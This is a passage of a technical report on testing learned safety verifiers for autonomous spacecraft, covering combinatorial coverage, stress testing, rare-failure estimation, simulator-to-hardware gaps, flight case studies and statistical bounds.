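| 3 | 83.1% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 66.8% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 65.8% |

The 94.0% here is compatible with the 82% above because the first is the share of combinations covered and the second is the share of pairs with no gaps. For example, if 82% of pairs had full coverage, 16% had three-quarters coverage and the remaining 2% had half, the average would be about 95%.

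The engineers built their tests around particular scenarios, and the gaps probably arose because many of those tests shared most of their settings. Any particular combination of five on/off variables has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in a random test, so 7,489 random tests would almost certainly have included it. Some missing combinations may also be impossible on the real spacecraft. A verifier's test report should list the missing combinations, so that someone who knows the spacecraft can decide which ones matter.

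Passing a test with a given combination of faults doesn't establish that a learned verifier works correctly for that combination, although Kuhn and colleagues write that engineers can be confident of this for software. The setting "moderate loss of thrust", for example, covers a range of values, and the correct decision can change within it. A test may also contain a combination without producing a hazardous action, in which case it provides no evidence about misses. Coverage helps engineers find combinations the tests left out, but it doesn't measure the miss rate.

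### Eight runs, and why they aren't enough

A *covering array* is a list of tests that contains every combination of any two factors, or any three, in very few runs. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the exact minimum for pairs of on/off factors. The number of runs, n, is the smallest for which

C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ the number of factors,

where ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. Seven runs are enough for C(6, 4) = 15 factors and eight runs for C(7, 4) = 35, so 20 faults need eight runs.

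In run 1 of the eight runs, every fault is off. Each fault is then on in exactly four of the other seven runs, and no two faults have the same four. Any two faults must be on together at least once, because two sets of four runs can't fit into seven without overlapping. Each must also be on without the other at least once, because the two sets are the same size but differ. Both are off in run 1. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) documents a free software function that builds such an array. Covering every on/off combination of three faults takes more runs, but the number is still manageable, at 15 runs for 12 faults.

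This array turns on too many faults at once. Each of the 20 faults is on in four runs, so the seven runs that contain any faults average more than 11 each. A satellite in that condition would probably do nothing worth testing. Even if it failed in an interesting way, engineers couldn't tell which faults were responsible.

One failure can also disrupt a run and prevent it from testing other behaviour, which Dumlu (2011), in a thesis on software testing, calls *masking*. Suppose one of the 20 faults puts the satellite straight into safe mode. In the four of seven runs where that fault is on, the policy proposes nothing, so the verifier has nothing to judge. On average, about a fifth of the pairs among the other 19 faults are on together only in those four runs, so they would go untested even though the coverage report would show 100%.

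The better design injects each of the 190 fault pairs separately and uses arrays to vary everything else. For the seven factors in the test space above, an array that contains every pair of settings needs at least 28 runs, because each of the seven actions must occur in each of the four operating modes. All 190 fault pairs therefore need at least 5,320 runs, compared with 861,840 to test every pair under every condition. If each run takes ten minutes on a flight processor working in real time, 5,320 runs take about five weeks and 861,840 take 16 years.

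This smaller set of tests may never combine three particular settings. For example, an array could include a low battery in eclipse and a late burn in eclipse, but never all three conditions together. Lawrence and colleagues cite evidence that most software errors involve only a few parameters. That evidence comes from conventional programs, though, and many small influences can together push a neural network's score across the threshold. Engineers should therefore add random combinations to the array, and use larger arrays for the fault pairs that cause the most misses.

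Testing fault pairs requires a simulator that can inject them. Fesq and colleagues use Syssim, an open-source Python simulator that represents a spacecraft component by component and lets users define and inject their own faults. They connected it to MONSID, a program that identifies failed components by comparing their behaviour with software models. In their demonstration, a simulated satellite with spare sensors and actuators had several faults at once. Another program checked whether enough components still worked to control the satellite, and let it continue with reduced performance instead of going into safe mode.

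This is a good setting for testing a verifier because the satellite keeps making decisions after a second fault. But a verifier that relies on MONSID's diagnosis inherits its mistakes, so the tests should include cases where the diagnosis is late or identifies the wrong component.

### Searching for likely failures

An array spreads its runs evenly over the test space, whether or not a region looks dangerous. *Adaptive stress testing* uses the results of earlier runs to decide where to look next. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and error to cause failures. For a verifier, it would work as follows:

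1. At each step of a simulated flight, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a loss of thrust.
2. The simulator applies it, and the policy, verifier and backup respond.
3. The program receives a higher score for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones. If the flight ends without a failure, it loses points according to how far from failure the spacecraft stayed.
4. The program adjusts its choices and starts another flight.

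The search looks for the most probable path that ends in failure. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its disturbances, and maximizing this product is equivalent to maximizing the sum of their logarithms. Suppose the inspector can reach the keep-out zone in two ways. In one, a thruster sticks (1 in 1,000) while the star tracker is blinded (1 in 100), for a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. In the other, the range sensor makes three moderate errors in a row, each with a probability of 5%, for a combined probability of 1 in 8,000. The search should return the three sensor errors, although an engineer might have thought of the stuck thruster first.

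Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version of the search, which looks for disturbances that make one system fail but not the other. Applied to the four-arm trial, it could look for flights that fail with the learned verifier but succeed with only the fixed rules. The verifier does harm in these flights, which may be too rare for random testing to find.

Hobbs and colleagues used both combinatorial and adaptive stress testing on their neural attitude controller before its flight. They ran these tests on a simple simulator, where each run takes little compute. They report that their tests with real hardware have not yet included injected faults. The flight therefore shows that such testing is practical, but not that it predicts how the controller behaves with broken equipment.

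If the search finds no failure, engineers still can't calculate a failure probability. The upper bound of about 3/n after n successes holds only for independent flights drawn as they would occur in operation. A search program chooses each flight based on earlier ones and may use a million runs to try small variations of the same unproductive scenario. A long list of failures also doesn't mean that failures are common, because the program was searching for them.

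The total probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path to failure. If there are 1,000 separate paths, each with a one-in-a-million probability, the total is 1 in 1,000. An overview of safety validation by the Stanford AI Lab therefore treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks.

### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

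The direct way to estimate a failure probability is to simulate flights at random and count the failures. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, call this inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare. They also warn that speeding it up can give misleading probabilities. *Importance sampling* simulates rare conditions more often than they would occur in flight, then corrects the estimate for the difference.

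Let x stand for everything that varies between runs, including the faults. Let p(x) be its probability in flight, and let f(x) be 1 if the verifier accepts a hazardous action in that run and 0 otherwise. The probability of such an acceptance is

P = Σ f(x) p(x).

Suppose the tester draws runs with different probabilities, q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

P = Σ f(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × q(x).

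This is the average of f(x) × p(x)/q(x) over runs drawn with the tester's probabilities. The estimate from n runs is therefore

P ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs in which the verifier accepted a hazardous action.

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the run's *weight*. A condition that the tester has made 5,000 times as common as in flight has a weight of 1/5,000.

If a pair of faults coincides by chance in 1 month in 10,000 and the tester includes it in half of 1,000 runs, each run with the pair has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the verifier accepts a hazardous action in 50 runs, all of them with the pair, the estimated probability of such a failure is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 per month. A simpler calculation gives the same result. The verifier fails in 50 of the 500 runs with the pair, or 10%, and 10% of 1 in 10,000 is 1 in 100,000. Ordinary random sampling would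 need about five million runs to find 50 such failures.

The result covers only failures with this fault pair. Each of the 500 runs without the pair has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would have added 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, 200 times its current value. Even though none of them failed, the 95% upper bound on failure without the pair is about 0.6% per month. Importance sampling has measured the rare condition well, but engineers need a separate, larger test of ordinary conditions.

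An error in the assumed rate of the fault pair makes the estimate wrong by the same factor. If a voltage dip makes the two faults coincide in 1 month in 200, the correct weight is 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, and the same 50 failures give an estimate of 1 in 2,000 per month. Over 24 months, the chance of an accepted hazardous action rises from 0.024% to about 1.2%. If engineers extended the satellite's safety claim to pairs of faults, this pair alone would exceed the 1% limit. More simulated runs would not reveal the mistake, because it is in p(x), which comes from outside the simulation. The report should therefore give the 10% failure rate when both faults are present separately from the assumed rate of the pair, so that engineers can update the result when they learn more about the equipment.

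Failure probabilities are harder to estimate for long flights. If the tester changes the probabilities at every step, a run's weight is the product of the ratios from every step. Over the 550 decisions of one orbit, ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 240, while ratios of 0.99 multiply to 0.004. A few runs with very large weights can then dominate the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) write in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that existing methods do not scale to such long sequences of decisions in systems with many possible states. Their alternative learns which disturbances to sample in each state as the test proceeds. Any method has to give every path to failure some chance of being sampled, because the estimate leaves out any combination of faults that the tester never samples, however dangerous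 it is.

### When the average hides a weak region

Suppose a verifier misses 0.5% of hazards in normal conditions and 40% when the spacecraft has a fault. Its overall miss rate depends on how many of the test hazards involve a fault:

| Share of test hazards with a fault | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 40% ≈ 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 40% ≈ 4.5% |

The verifier is the same in both rows. A tester could get a result below 1% by deliberately including few faults, or could include few unintentionally by drawing test flights from ordinary operations.

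Even a test that matched the mission's fault rate exactly could have the wrong mix of hazards with and without faults, because faults also make hazardous actions more likely. If the satellite has a fault 1% of the time, but its policy proposes hazardous actions 20 times as often during a fault, about 17% of the hazards occur with a fault. The overall miss rate is then about 7%. The acceptance test should limit the miss rate in each region of the test space. Ruling out a 1% miss rate takes 299 independent hazards without a miss, so testing all 190 fault pairs this way would take about 57,000 hazards. That is practical in a fast simulator but not on hardware, which is one reason to use the simulator to decide which pairs to repeat on hardware.

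### Faults outside the training range

Tests should also report separate results for the regions that training left out. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, June 2026) provides evidence from a simulated spacecraft using AMPLE-GNC, a guidance, navigation and control system. A small language model turns instructions into a formal planning language, a verifier checks the result against constraints, and a learned controller moves the spacecraft. A runtime shield enforces nine formal rules on all three.

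The controller infers from the spacecraft's motion which actuator fault has occurred and adapts. Within the range of faults randomised in training, it recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4% of faults that changed its strength. A conventional controller with no information about the faults recovered from none, and the best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55% of the faults that changed an actuator's strength.

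A retrained version of the learned controller failed to recover in 33–43% of cases outside the training range, compared with 2–6% for the original version inside it, although the retraining could account for part of the difference. When Shojaei added four times as much data from inside the range, performance got worse. He concludes that the breadth of the randomisation, not the amount of data, determines how well the controller handles new faults.

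The language model's results are consistent with this. It produced exact translations for 38% of instructions with unfamiliar phrasing, and for 48% after retraining on more varied phrasing. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on a learned controller for a machine with varying payloads. As training continued, improving the policy's precision where data was plentiful made it perform worse where data was scarce. The paper suggests widening the payload range in stages and retraining the safety check at each stage.

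These percentages measure how often a controller recovers, so they can't be used as miss rates for a verifier. Outside its training range, a verifier might refuse nearly every action, which would be safe if the backup worked, or it might accept hazardous actions with high confidence. The AMPLE-GNC results don't show which is more likely. For verifiers too, engineers should report results inside and outside the randomisation range separately, and should not treat many tests inside it as evidence about faults beyond it. For faults that the simulator can't represent, they need other evidence, such as hardware tests.

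The safe hold that suppressed a capable controller in Shojaei's tests latched, so the spacecraft stayed in it once it engaged. If a controller needed time to identify a fault, the hold could take over just before the controller would have recovered. Shojaei replaced this hold with a recovery deadline set by conformal calibration, and the shield took account of whether the controller was still adapting. The controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught cases in which the controller failed to recover.

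A latching safe hold also causes masking in tests, because once it engages, the rest of the run no longer tests the policy or the verifier. Testers can run each fault pair twice, once with safe hold active and once with the simulator only recording when it would have engaged. The second run shows whether the spacecraft would have recovered without safe hold and how the verifier would have judged the actions that followed.

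## Measuring the gap between simulator and hardware

Testing a verifier in the simulator it was trained in may not expose the errors it learned there. Engineers can find some of these errors on the ground by replacing simulated parts with real ones, but each test setting exposes only certain kinds.

### Four ways to mislabel the same burn

Suppose the inspector satellite is 50 m from the keep-out zone and its policy proposes a burn to a closing speed of 0.95 m/s. With braking of 0.01 m/s², the inspector needs 45 m to stop, so the simulator labels the burn safe. Any one of four errors could make that label wrong:

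| Gap | What the simulator leaves out | Result on the real spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The inspector is 25% heavier than its model | It needs 56 m to stop |
| Sensors and actuators | Reflections make the range sensor read 10 m too far | Only 40 m remain |
| Timing | The braking command reaches the thrusters 8 seconds late | It coasts 7.6 m first and needs 53 m in all |
| Missing events | A sheet of insulation has come off the target and floats 8 m outside the zone | It hits the sheet after 42 m |

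Engineers need to tell these errors apart because the remedies differ. They can fix a wrong mass by correcting a single number. A late command may show up only when the software runs on its flight processor. The simulator doesn't include the loose insulation at all, so neither tuning it nor running it more times will reproduce that error.

Some errors in the dynamics are also harder to correct than a wrong mass. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, give the example of a robot arm on a free-floating spacecraft. When the arm moves, it pushes the spacecraft the other way, so a joint rotation puts the gripper in a different place than it would on a fixed laboratory bench. A verifier trained with a fixed base could accept a reach that makes the arm hit the target's solar panel.

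### What each test setting can reveal

| Setting | What is real | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The decision software | Design errors, and sensitivity to errors that engineers thought of | Anything the model omits |
| Processor-in-the-loop | Also the flight processor | Computing delays, faulty interfaces, effects of lower numerical precision | Real sensors, actuators and motion |
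| Hardware-in-the-loop | Also control boards, wheels or sensors | Dead zones, noise, slow or missing responses | Errors in the motion, which is still simulated |
| Air bearing | A moving mock-up | Errors in real motion and control | Free motion in all directions |
| Flight | Everything | The combined effect of all four gaps | Conditions and faults that did not occur |

Running a verifier on its target processor can change its decisions even when every result arrives on time. Engineers often convert a network to less precise numbers so that it fits on a small chip. Wang and colleagues cite a network that locates a spacecraft in camera data. After conversion, its average error score nearly tripled, and the number of unusable results rose from 1 to 162 out of 35,889. A similar shift in a verifier's danger score could move an action across the decision threshold.

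A mock satellite on a flat air bearing floats on a thin film of air, so it can slide in two directions and turn about one axis. A spherical bearing lets it rotate but not slide. Both bearings add their own drag or inertia, and a policy can end up compensating for these effects.

In other laboratories, robotic arms or drones carry mock satellites along scaled-down paths. Hobbs and colleagues give a scale at which 1 m in the laboratory represents 1,000 m in space, so a positioning error of 1 cm represents one of 10 m. Errors this large make the setup a demanding test of robustness, but they are a poor estimate of the noise in flight.

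Supporting a vehicle's weight in ground tests does not reproduce every effect of low gravity, because low gravity also changes how soil behaves. In aircraft flights that briefly reduce gravity, wheels gripped less and sank deeper than in ground tests with the same load. A verifier for a rover's route could therefore be wrong about sand even after a careful test with the rover's weight supported.

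Few studies get as far as hardware. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, sorted 203 papers on spacecraft that learn by trial and error, giving each paper one main test setting:

| Main test setting | Papers |
|---|---|
| Simulation, or setting not specified | 189 |
| Flight processor or flight software | 2 |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | 5 |
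| Physical testbed | 4 |
| Orbit | 3 |

The three papers in the last row describe only two flight demonstrations: InnoCube's attitude controller and Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. Astrobee's first attempt to return to its dock triggered a safe recovery. An operator had to start the second attempt, which succeeded.

The count covers policies, so there is presumably even less evidence for learned verifiers. Even a hardware test may not involve the learned software. In one formation-flying study, eight vehicles on air bearings followed paths computed in advance, and the policy made no decisions during the test. A test report should therefore state which program chose the actions.

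### InnoCube's reaction wheels

The most detailed published comparison of a learned controller in simulation and in orbit comes from the InnoCube satellite. Djebko and colleagues trained a neural network, LeLaR, entirely in simulation to turn the 4.2 kg satellite. The network commands a torque from each of three reaction wheels once a second. During training, the team varied the satellite's resistance to rotation by up to 15% on each axis and added sensor noise they had measured in a vacuum chamber.

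LeLaR's first flight test took place on 30 October 2025. The satellite settled to within 1° of its target on every axis after 114 seconds, although operators had limited the wheels' speed and torque more tightly than in training.

The real wheels behaved differently from the simulated ones. After start-up, a wheel could respond with a random delay of up to about 20 seconds. Near zero speed, one wheel did not respond to commands for several seconds. The measured speeds could also jump by more than 150 rpm. In one test, a reading jumped by about 185 rpm while the satellite's attitude stayed the same, so the error had to be in the measurement.

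Djebko and colleagues left these effects out of the simulator on purpose, to see whether the controller could cope without them. They did retrain it for the new safety limits, then flew two sets of manoeuvres in December 2025 and simulated the same ones:

| | Simulation | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Seven repeated turns: settled within 1° | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Average time to settle | 34 s | 66 s |
| Six different turns: settled within 1° | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
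| Average time to settle | 50 s | 87 s |

The satellite's standard controller met the 1° criterion in three of the seven repeated turns and two of the six different ones. Its designers had needed an accuracy of only about 17° for the most demanding task, and nobody retuned it after launch, so Djebko and colleagues treat it as a reference rather than a competitor.

They scored only the *steady state*, which begins once the error on every axis has stayed below 1° for at least 15 seconds. They explain that, with few tests available, the earlier motion was harder to compare because it was difficult to observe and repeat, and depended heavily on disturbances, timing and the wheels' irregular behaviour. But the times in the table show that the simulator was off by nearly a factor of two for this unscored part of the manoeuvre.

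The pointing error was measured with the same gyroscopes that the controller used. InnoCube has no star tracker, so a slow drift in the gyroscopes could have turned the satellite away from its target without appearing in the results. This matters little for a study of control, but a test of whether a camera stayed pointed away from the Sun would need an independent measurement.

A separate program called the Safety Cage monitored the experiments. Its main limits were:

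- a wheel speed of 1,500 rpm on two axes and 700 rpm on the third;
- a commanded torque equivalent to 100 rpm per second;
- a rotation rate of 20° per second on each axis.

Operators also limited each experiment to 15 minutes. If a reading exceeded a limit, the Cage would switch off the controller and stop all actuator commands, and an operator would have to reset the system. Stopping all commands was safe for InnoCube because its solar panels produce enough power even while it tumbles. Wang and colleagues point out that a robot touching another spacecraft might instead need to hold its position or retreat.

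The Cage never intervened, so the flights don't show how many hazards it would catch. They do suggest that jumps in the wheel speed readings could cause false shutdowns. The 185 rpm jump occurred on the axis with the 700 rpm limit. Unless the Cage filters such readings, a similar jump would stop the experiment whenever that wheel's actual speed was above 515 rpm.

### Why a controller can tolerate more than a verifier

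The LeLaR controller tolerated the faulty wheels because it kept receiving new measurements. If a wheel did nothing for 20 seconds, the satellite was still off target afterwards, and the controller commanded the torque again. A verifier can't correct its mistakes this way, because once it has accepted a hazardous action, detecting the error a second later doesn't help.

Suppose a satellite is turning its camera towards the Sun at 1° per second, and the simulator predicts that its wheels will stop the turn 10° before the camera's Sun limit. The verifier accepts the turn. In orbit, the wheel that should stop it does not respond for 20 seconds, so the camera goes 10° past the limit. The controller then brings the satellite back and holds it within 1° of the target. A test of steady-state pointing would record a success, even though the Sun had shone into the camera.

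InnoCube sometimes turned much faster than this. One December test began at about 6° per second, fast enough to turn the satellite more than 120° in 20 seconds without control. The controller settled within 58 seconds. This is a good result for a controller, but a verifier trained on the same simulator would have been wrong about almost everything the satellite did before it settled.

A wide randomisation range can also help a policy more than a verifier, because a policy can succeed by choosing cautious actions that work across the whole range. A verifier has to place the boundary between safe and hazardous actions correctly, and even a small error in the simulator moves that boundary.

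### From thousands of simulations to one flight

Hobbs and colleagues tested their neural attitude controller in each setting in turn. It had to point a CubeSat's sensor in a chosen direction and turn away when the Sun came within 45° of the sensor's axis. It chose attitude waypoints, and a conventional controller moved the satellite between them.

Before the flight, the team ran thousands of tests in a simple simulator, and also ten tests with the flight processor and eight with hardware. For the processor tests, a more detailed simulator on another computer sent telemetry to the processor and received its commands. The hardware tests added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board and a set of reaction wheels.

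The ten processor tests revealed two problems. The network was issuing commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, and the software had an error in its waypoint calculation. Thousands of simple runs had exposed neither problem, so more of them would probably not have helped.

The team ran only eight hardware tests. Even if all eight had been free of failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 31%, because 0.69^8 is about 0.05. The team injected no sensor or actuator faults and did not measure the force the wheels produced. The tests could show that the parts worked together, but they provide almost no evidence about rare failures or flight with a broken wheel.

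In orbit, the controller kept the sensor away from the Sun, and the flight results closely matched those from all the ground settings. The attitude error stayed below 5° for most of the tests. The largest differences came while the satellite was settling after big turns, which is also when InnoCube's behavior differed from its simulator's.

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. However, they made the comparison plots after the flight, using the actual starting conditions, because nobody can know these precisely days or weeks ahead. This is a sound way to measure the simulator's errors because it removes errors in the starting state, but it also makes the agreement look closer than it would in a real forecast. A verifier in flight has to work from an estimated state, so its predictions include both kinds of error.

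An error of 5° does not affect the decision if the simulator predicts that the sensor will stay 60° from the Sun, but if it predicts 48°, the same error could put the sensor inside the 45° limit. The flight also covered familiar conditions, since BetterNet, a learned watchdog, gave it a low unfamiliarity score compared with the simulations.

### A laboratory without an orbit

Sometimes the equipment works as it did on the ground, but its surroundings change faster. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) tests a system that keeps a space computer from overheating. A learned controller adjusts the speed of 15 processor cores, and a small language model periodically changes how much the controller experiments with new settings.

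In the laboratory, fans cooled the computer and the room temperature changed slowly. Over 24 hours, adding the language model reduced the average number of temperature violations from 89 to 51. The model needed between 40 seconds and more than 8 minutes to answer, but the delay did little harm because conditions had changed little by then.

The version on the outside of the International Space Station had no fans. It went through about 45 minutes of sunlight and 45 minutes of darkness in each orbit. Mousist first had the language model review the results every 15 minutes, then every 90 minutes to match the orbit:

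| Setting | Violations without the language model | Violations with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, 60-minute reviews | 89 | 51 | 42% fewer |
| Orbit, 15-minute reviews | 66 | 82 | 24% more |
| Orbit, 90-minute reviews | 66 | 22 | 66% fewer |

Mousist attributes the result in the middle row to advice that was often out of date. The satellite could pass from darkness into sunlight while the model was still working, and the controller would then start experimenting when it should have been cautious. With 90-minute reviews, the previous orbit was a good guide to the next one.

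The increase in the middle row is uncertain because the counts varied widely between runs (66 ± 24 without the model and 82 ± 33 with it). The later reduction is clearer, although both orbital rows use the same baseline. In addition, ASTREA's language model adjusts a controller rather than judging individual actions.

Even so, the case shows why engineers can't assess a delay by itself. The ground tests had measured the 8-minute delay on a flight-qualified processor, but they didn't include the orbit's heating cycle. A processor test of a verifier should therefore include the fastest changes expected in flight and check that each verdict is still valid when the spacecraft acts on it.

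### Two landings that the simulations did not cover

In October 2016, the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars. The agency's 2017 inquiry report traced the loss to the opening of the parachute, when the lander rotated faster than engineers had predicted and exceeded the range of the instrument that measured its rotation. The software kept using the saturated reading and built up a large error in its estimate of the lander's attitude. When it combined this estimate with radar data, it calculated that the lander was below ground level. The lander then released its parachute at a height of about 3.7 km and fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30.

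The inquiry listed the modelling of the parachute among the causes, because it had led engineers to expect much gentler motion. Two of the gaps combined here, since the motion that the simulation had underestimated saturated a sensor, and the software handled the saturation badly. Spinning the real instrument on a test bench could have shown how it saturates, but engineers would have taken the spin rate from the same optimistic simulation. Hardware tests therefore need to go beyond the conditions that the simulator predicts.

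Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed on the Moon in April 2023. The company reported a month later that the lander had flown over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. The radar correctly measured a sudden increase in altitude. Software designed to reject implausible readings classified the reading as a fault and ignored the radar from then on. The lander finished its planned descent about 5 km above the surface, ran out of fuel and fell.

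The company had changed the landing site after the main design review, and its landing simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The simulator may have been accurate for the original site. After a change of target, orbit or season, engineers should recheck which events the simulator leaves out, even if the software has not changed.

The Hakuto-R case is especially relevant because the component that failed was a check. It rejected a correct reading because the reading was unusual, and a learned verifier could reject a correct action for the same reason. Tests should therefore include unusual situations in which the right decision is to accept. Both landers used conventional software, so the accidents cannot be used to estimate an error rate for learned verifiers.

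### Rating the simulator

NASA's current *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) provides a formal way to describe how much trust a simulator deserves, and NASA (2026) has published a handbook on how to apply it. According to the handbook, NASA relies on models more than most industries do because it often builds one-of-a-kind spacecraft and can rarely test them in their real environment. A project has to follow the standard only if one of its governing documents requires it, but NASA strongly recommends it for critical decisions.

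The 2024 version rates the simulator separately from its use. Five factors cover how engineers built the simulator: the origin of its data, whether the code implements the intended equations, how well its results match reality, technical reviews, and management of the development. Six more cover a particular set of results: whether the use is permitted, the origin of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty, sensitivity to changed assumptions, technical reviews, and management of the analysis. Each factor gets a level from 0 to 4, with no partial credit.

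The factor closest to the simulator gap is *validation*, the comparison with reality:

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | The problem is clearly defined and the model's concept suits it |
| 2 | Some important outputs match measurements from a similar system |
| 3 | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment, over much of its operating range |
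| 4 | All outputs match the real system in its real environment, over the whole operating range |

A simulator can also reach levels 2 to 4 by matching a more detailed simulator that has already reached the same level.

For the inspector, measurements from a similar thruster might support level 2. Before launch, the inspector has no flight data of its own to support level 4. The standard also distinguishes the region where engineers have validated the simulator from the region where the spacecraft will operate, and these regions can differ for each output. A simulator might be well validated for pointing between two large turns but not for the turns themselves. An action that starts in the validated region may end outside it.

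The ratings are limited evidence for a verifier. The standard counts a simulation as matching a measurement only if their uncertainty ranges overlap. Eight noisy hardware tests give a wide range, which makes overlap easier. Projects therefore have to define in advance how close a match must be. For a verifier, the required accuracy should depend on how close its decisions come to the limit.

A high rating also applies only to the simulator. A verifier trained on a perfect simulator can still learn the wrong boundary. A low rating for one output may not matter if no safety decision depends on that output.

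### From hardware data back to the verifier

Wang and colleagues propose a cycle of diagnosis, updating and retesting for space robots. Adapted to a verifier, it would have five steps:

1. Keep the policy and verifier unchanged. For every decision, record the state estimate, the proposed action, the danger score, the command and the hardware's response, with accurate times.
2. Start the simulator from each recorded state, give it the recorded commands and compare the two paths. The differences should show which of the four gaps is responsible.
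3. Run the verifier on both the recorded and the simulated inputs, and compare its decisions near the threshold.
4. Widen the simulator's range of uncertainty to include what the hardware did, then relabel the actions, retrain the verifier and set a new threshold.
5. Test the new verifier in closed loop, on hardware runs that played no part in the update.

The first step needs more data than missions usually keep. The published InnoCube telemetry has one sample every two seconds, but the controller acted every second, so a replay from it would lack half the decisions.

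In the third step, high overall agreement can hide disagreement near the threshold. Suppose a test contains 500 decisions, and only 40 have scores close to the threshold. The verifier's verdicts on the simulator and hardware data differ in 12 of those 40 and in none of the others. The verdicts therefore match in 97.6% of all decisions but in only 70% of the close ones. A changed verdict doesn't show which of the two was right, so the reference judge has to decide each of the 12 cases.

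The fourth step can make the verifier too cautious. Suppose the simulator varies the inspector's braking between 0.0095 and 0.0105 m/s², and a thruster test gives 0.0085 m/s². It is safer to extend the range, for example down to 0.008 m/s², than to centre it on the new value, because one test does not show how much the thrusters vary. At 50 m from the zone, the fastest closing speed that is safe throughout the range then falls from 0.97 to 0.89 m/s. If the real braking is usually near 0.01 m/s², the verifier will refuse many burns that would have been safe.

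The same reasoning applies to delays. Leaving the wheels' dead time out of the simulator made sense for LeLaR, but it would leave a verifier with wrong labels. The simulator should include delays from zero to at least 20 seconds, and the labels should come from rollouts with those delays.

Replayed data can't replace the fifth step, because it doesn't show what would happen after the new verifier refused an action. Wang and colleagues recommend retesting the verifier under both the conditions that revealed the mismatch and the original range of conditions, because correcting for one wheel fault could make it worse in ordinary flight.

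### Combining many simulations with a few hardware runs

Hardware runs are scarce, but engineers can learn more from each one by pairing it with a simulated run from the same starting conditions. The pairs show how far the simulator is off, and thousands more simulated runs reduce the effect of chance.

Suppose the quantity of interest is the inspector's average stopping margin, the distance left when it comes to rest. Let there be n pairs and N further simulated runs, with starting conditions drawn in the same way. The estimate is

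Ȳ + β(X̄_N − X̄_n)

- Ȳ is the average of the n hardware results.
- X̄_n is the average of the n simulated results paired with them.
- X̄_N is the average of the N further simulated results.
- β is a weight that determines how strongly the simulations correct the hardware average.

For example, 20 hardware runs might have an average margin of 9 m, while simulated runs from the same starting conditions average 11 m. Another 10,000 simulated runs average 12 m, so the 20 starting conditions were about 1 m harder than usual in the simulator. With β = 0.8, the estimated average hardware margin is 9 + 0.8 × (12 − 11) = 9.8 m.

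The simulator overestimates the margin by about 2 m in this example. This does not bias the result, because both simulated averages contain the same error and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The correction is zero on average for any weight fixed in advance.

The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between paired results. Let σ_Y and σ_X be the standard deviations of the hardware and simulated results. If N is very large, the variance of the estimate is

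(σ_Y² − 2βρσ_Xσ_Y + β²σ_X²) / n

This is smallest when β = ρσ_Y/σ_X. Putting that value into the formula gives

σ_Y²(1 − ρ²) / n

An estimate from n hardware runs alone would have a variance of σ_Y²/n, so the n pairs are as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) hardware runs. At a correlation of 0.8, 20 pairs are equivalent to 20/0.36, or about 56, hardware runs. At 0.5, they are equivalent to only 27. With 100 further simulated runs instead of thousands, the equivalent at a correlation of 0.8 falls from 56 to about 43.

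Engineers have to estimate the correlation from the same few pairs. If 20 pairs show a correlation of 0.8 and the results are roughly normally distributed, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92. The 20 pairs could then be as informative as anywhere from 29 to 127 hardware runs without the simulator.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues tested a closely related method on robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). They report that it saved 20–25% of the hardware trials needed for a similar bound on performance. The formula would give a 64% saving at a correlation of 0.8, so engineers should measure the benefit for their own system before they cut a test campaign.

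### When no hardware run has failed

The method stops working when estimating how often a rare failure occurs, which is the most important question. If each result is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and none of the 20 hardware runs fails, the hardware results are all 0 and the correlation is undefined. The best weight estimated from the data is then zero, as are the estimated failure rate and its apparent uncertainty.

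Fixing the weight β in advance does not help. If β = 1 and there are no failures in the hardware tests or their simulated partners, the estimate equals the failure rate in the other simulations, with no correction from the hardware tests. If one of the 20 simulated partners fails instead, and the failure rate in the other simulations is 1%, the estimate is 0 + 0.01 − 0.05, or −4%, which is impossible.

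If none of the 20 hardware runs fails, engineers have to return to the simple bound, which puts the failure rate below about 14% with 95% confidence. They can't claim the 5% bound that 56 failure-free runs would give, because the figure of 56 depends on a correlation that nobody has observed.

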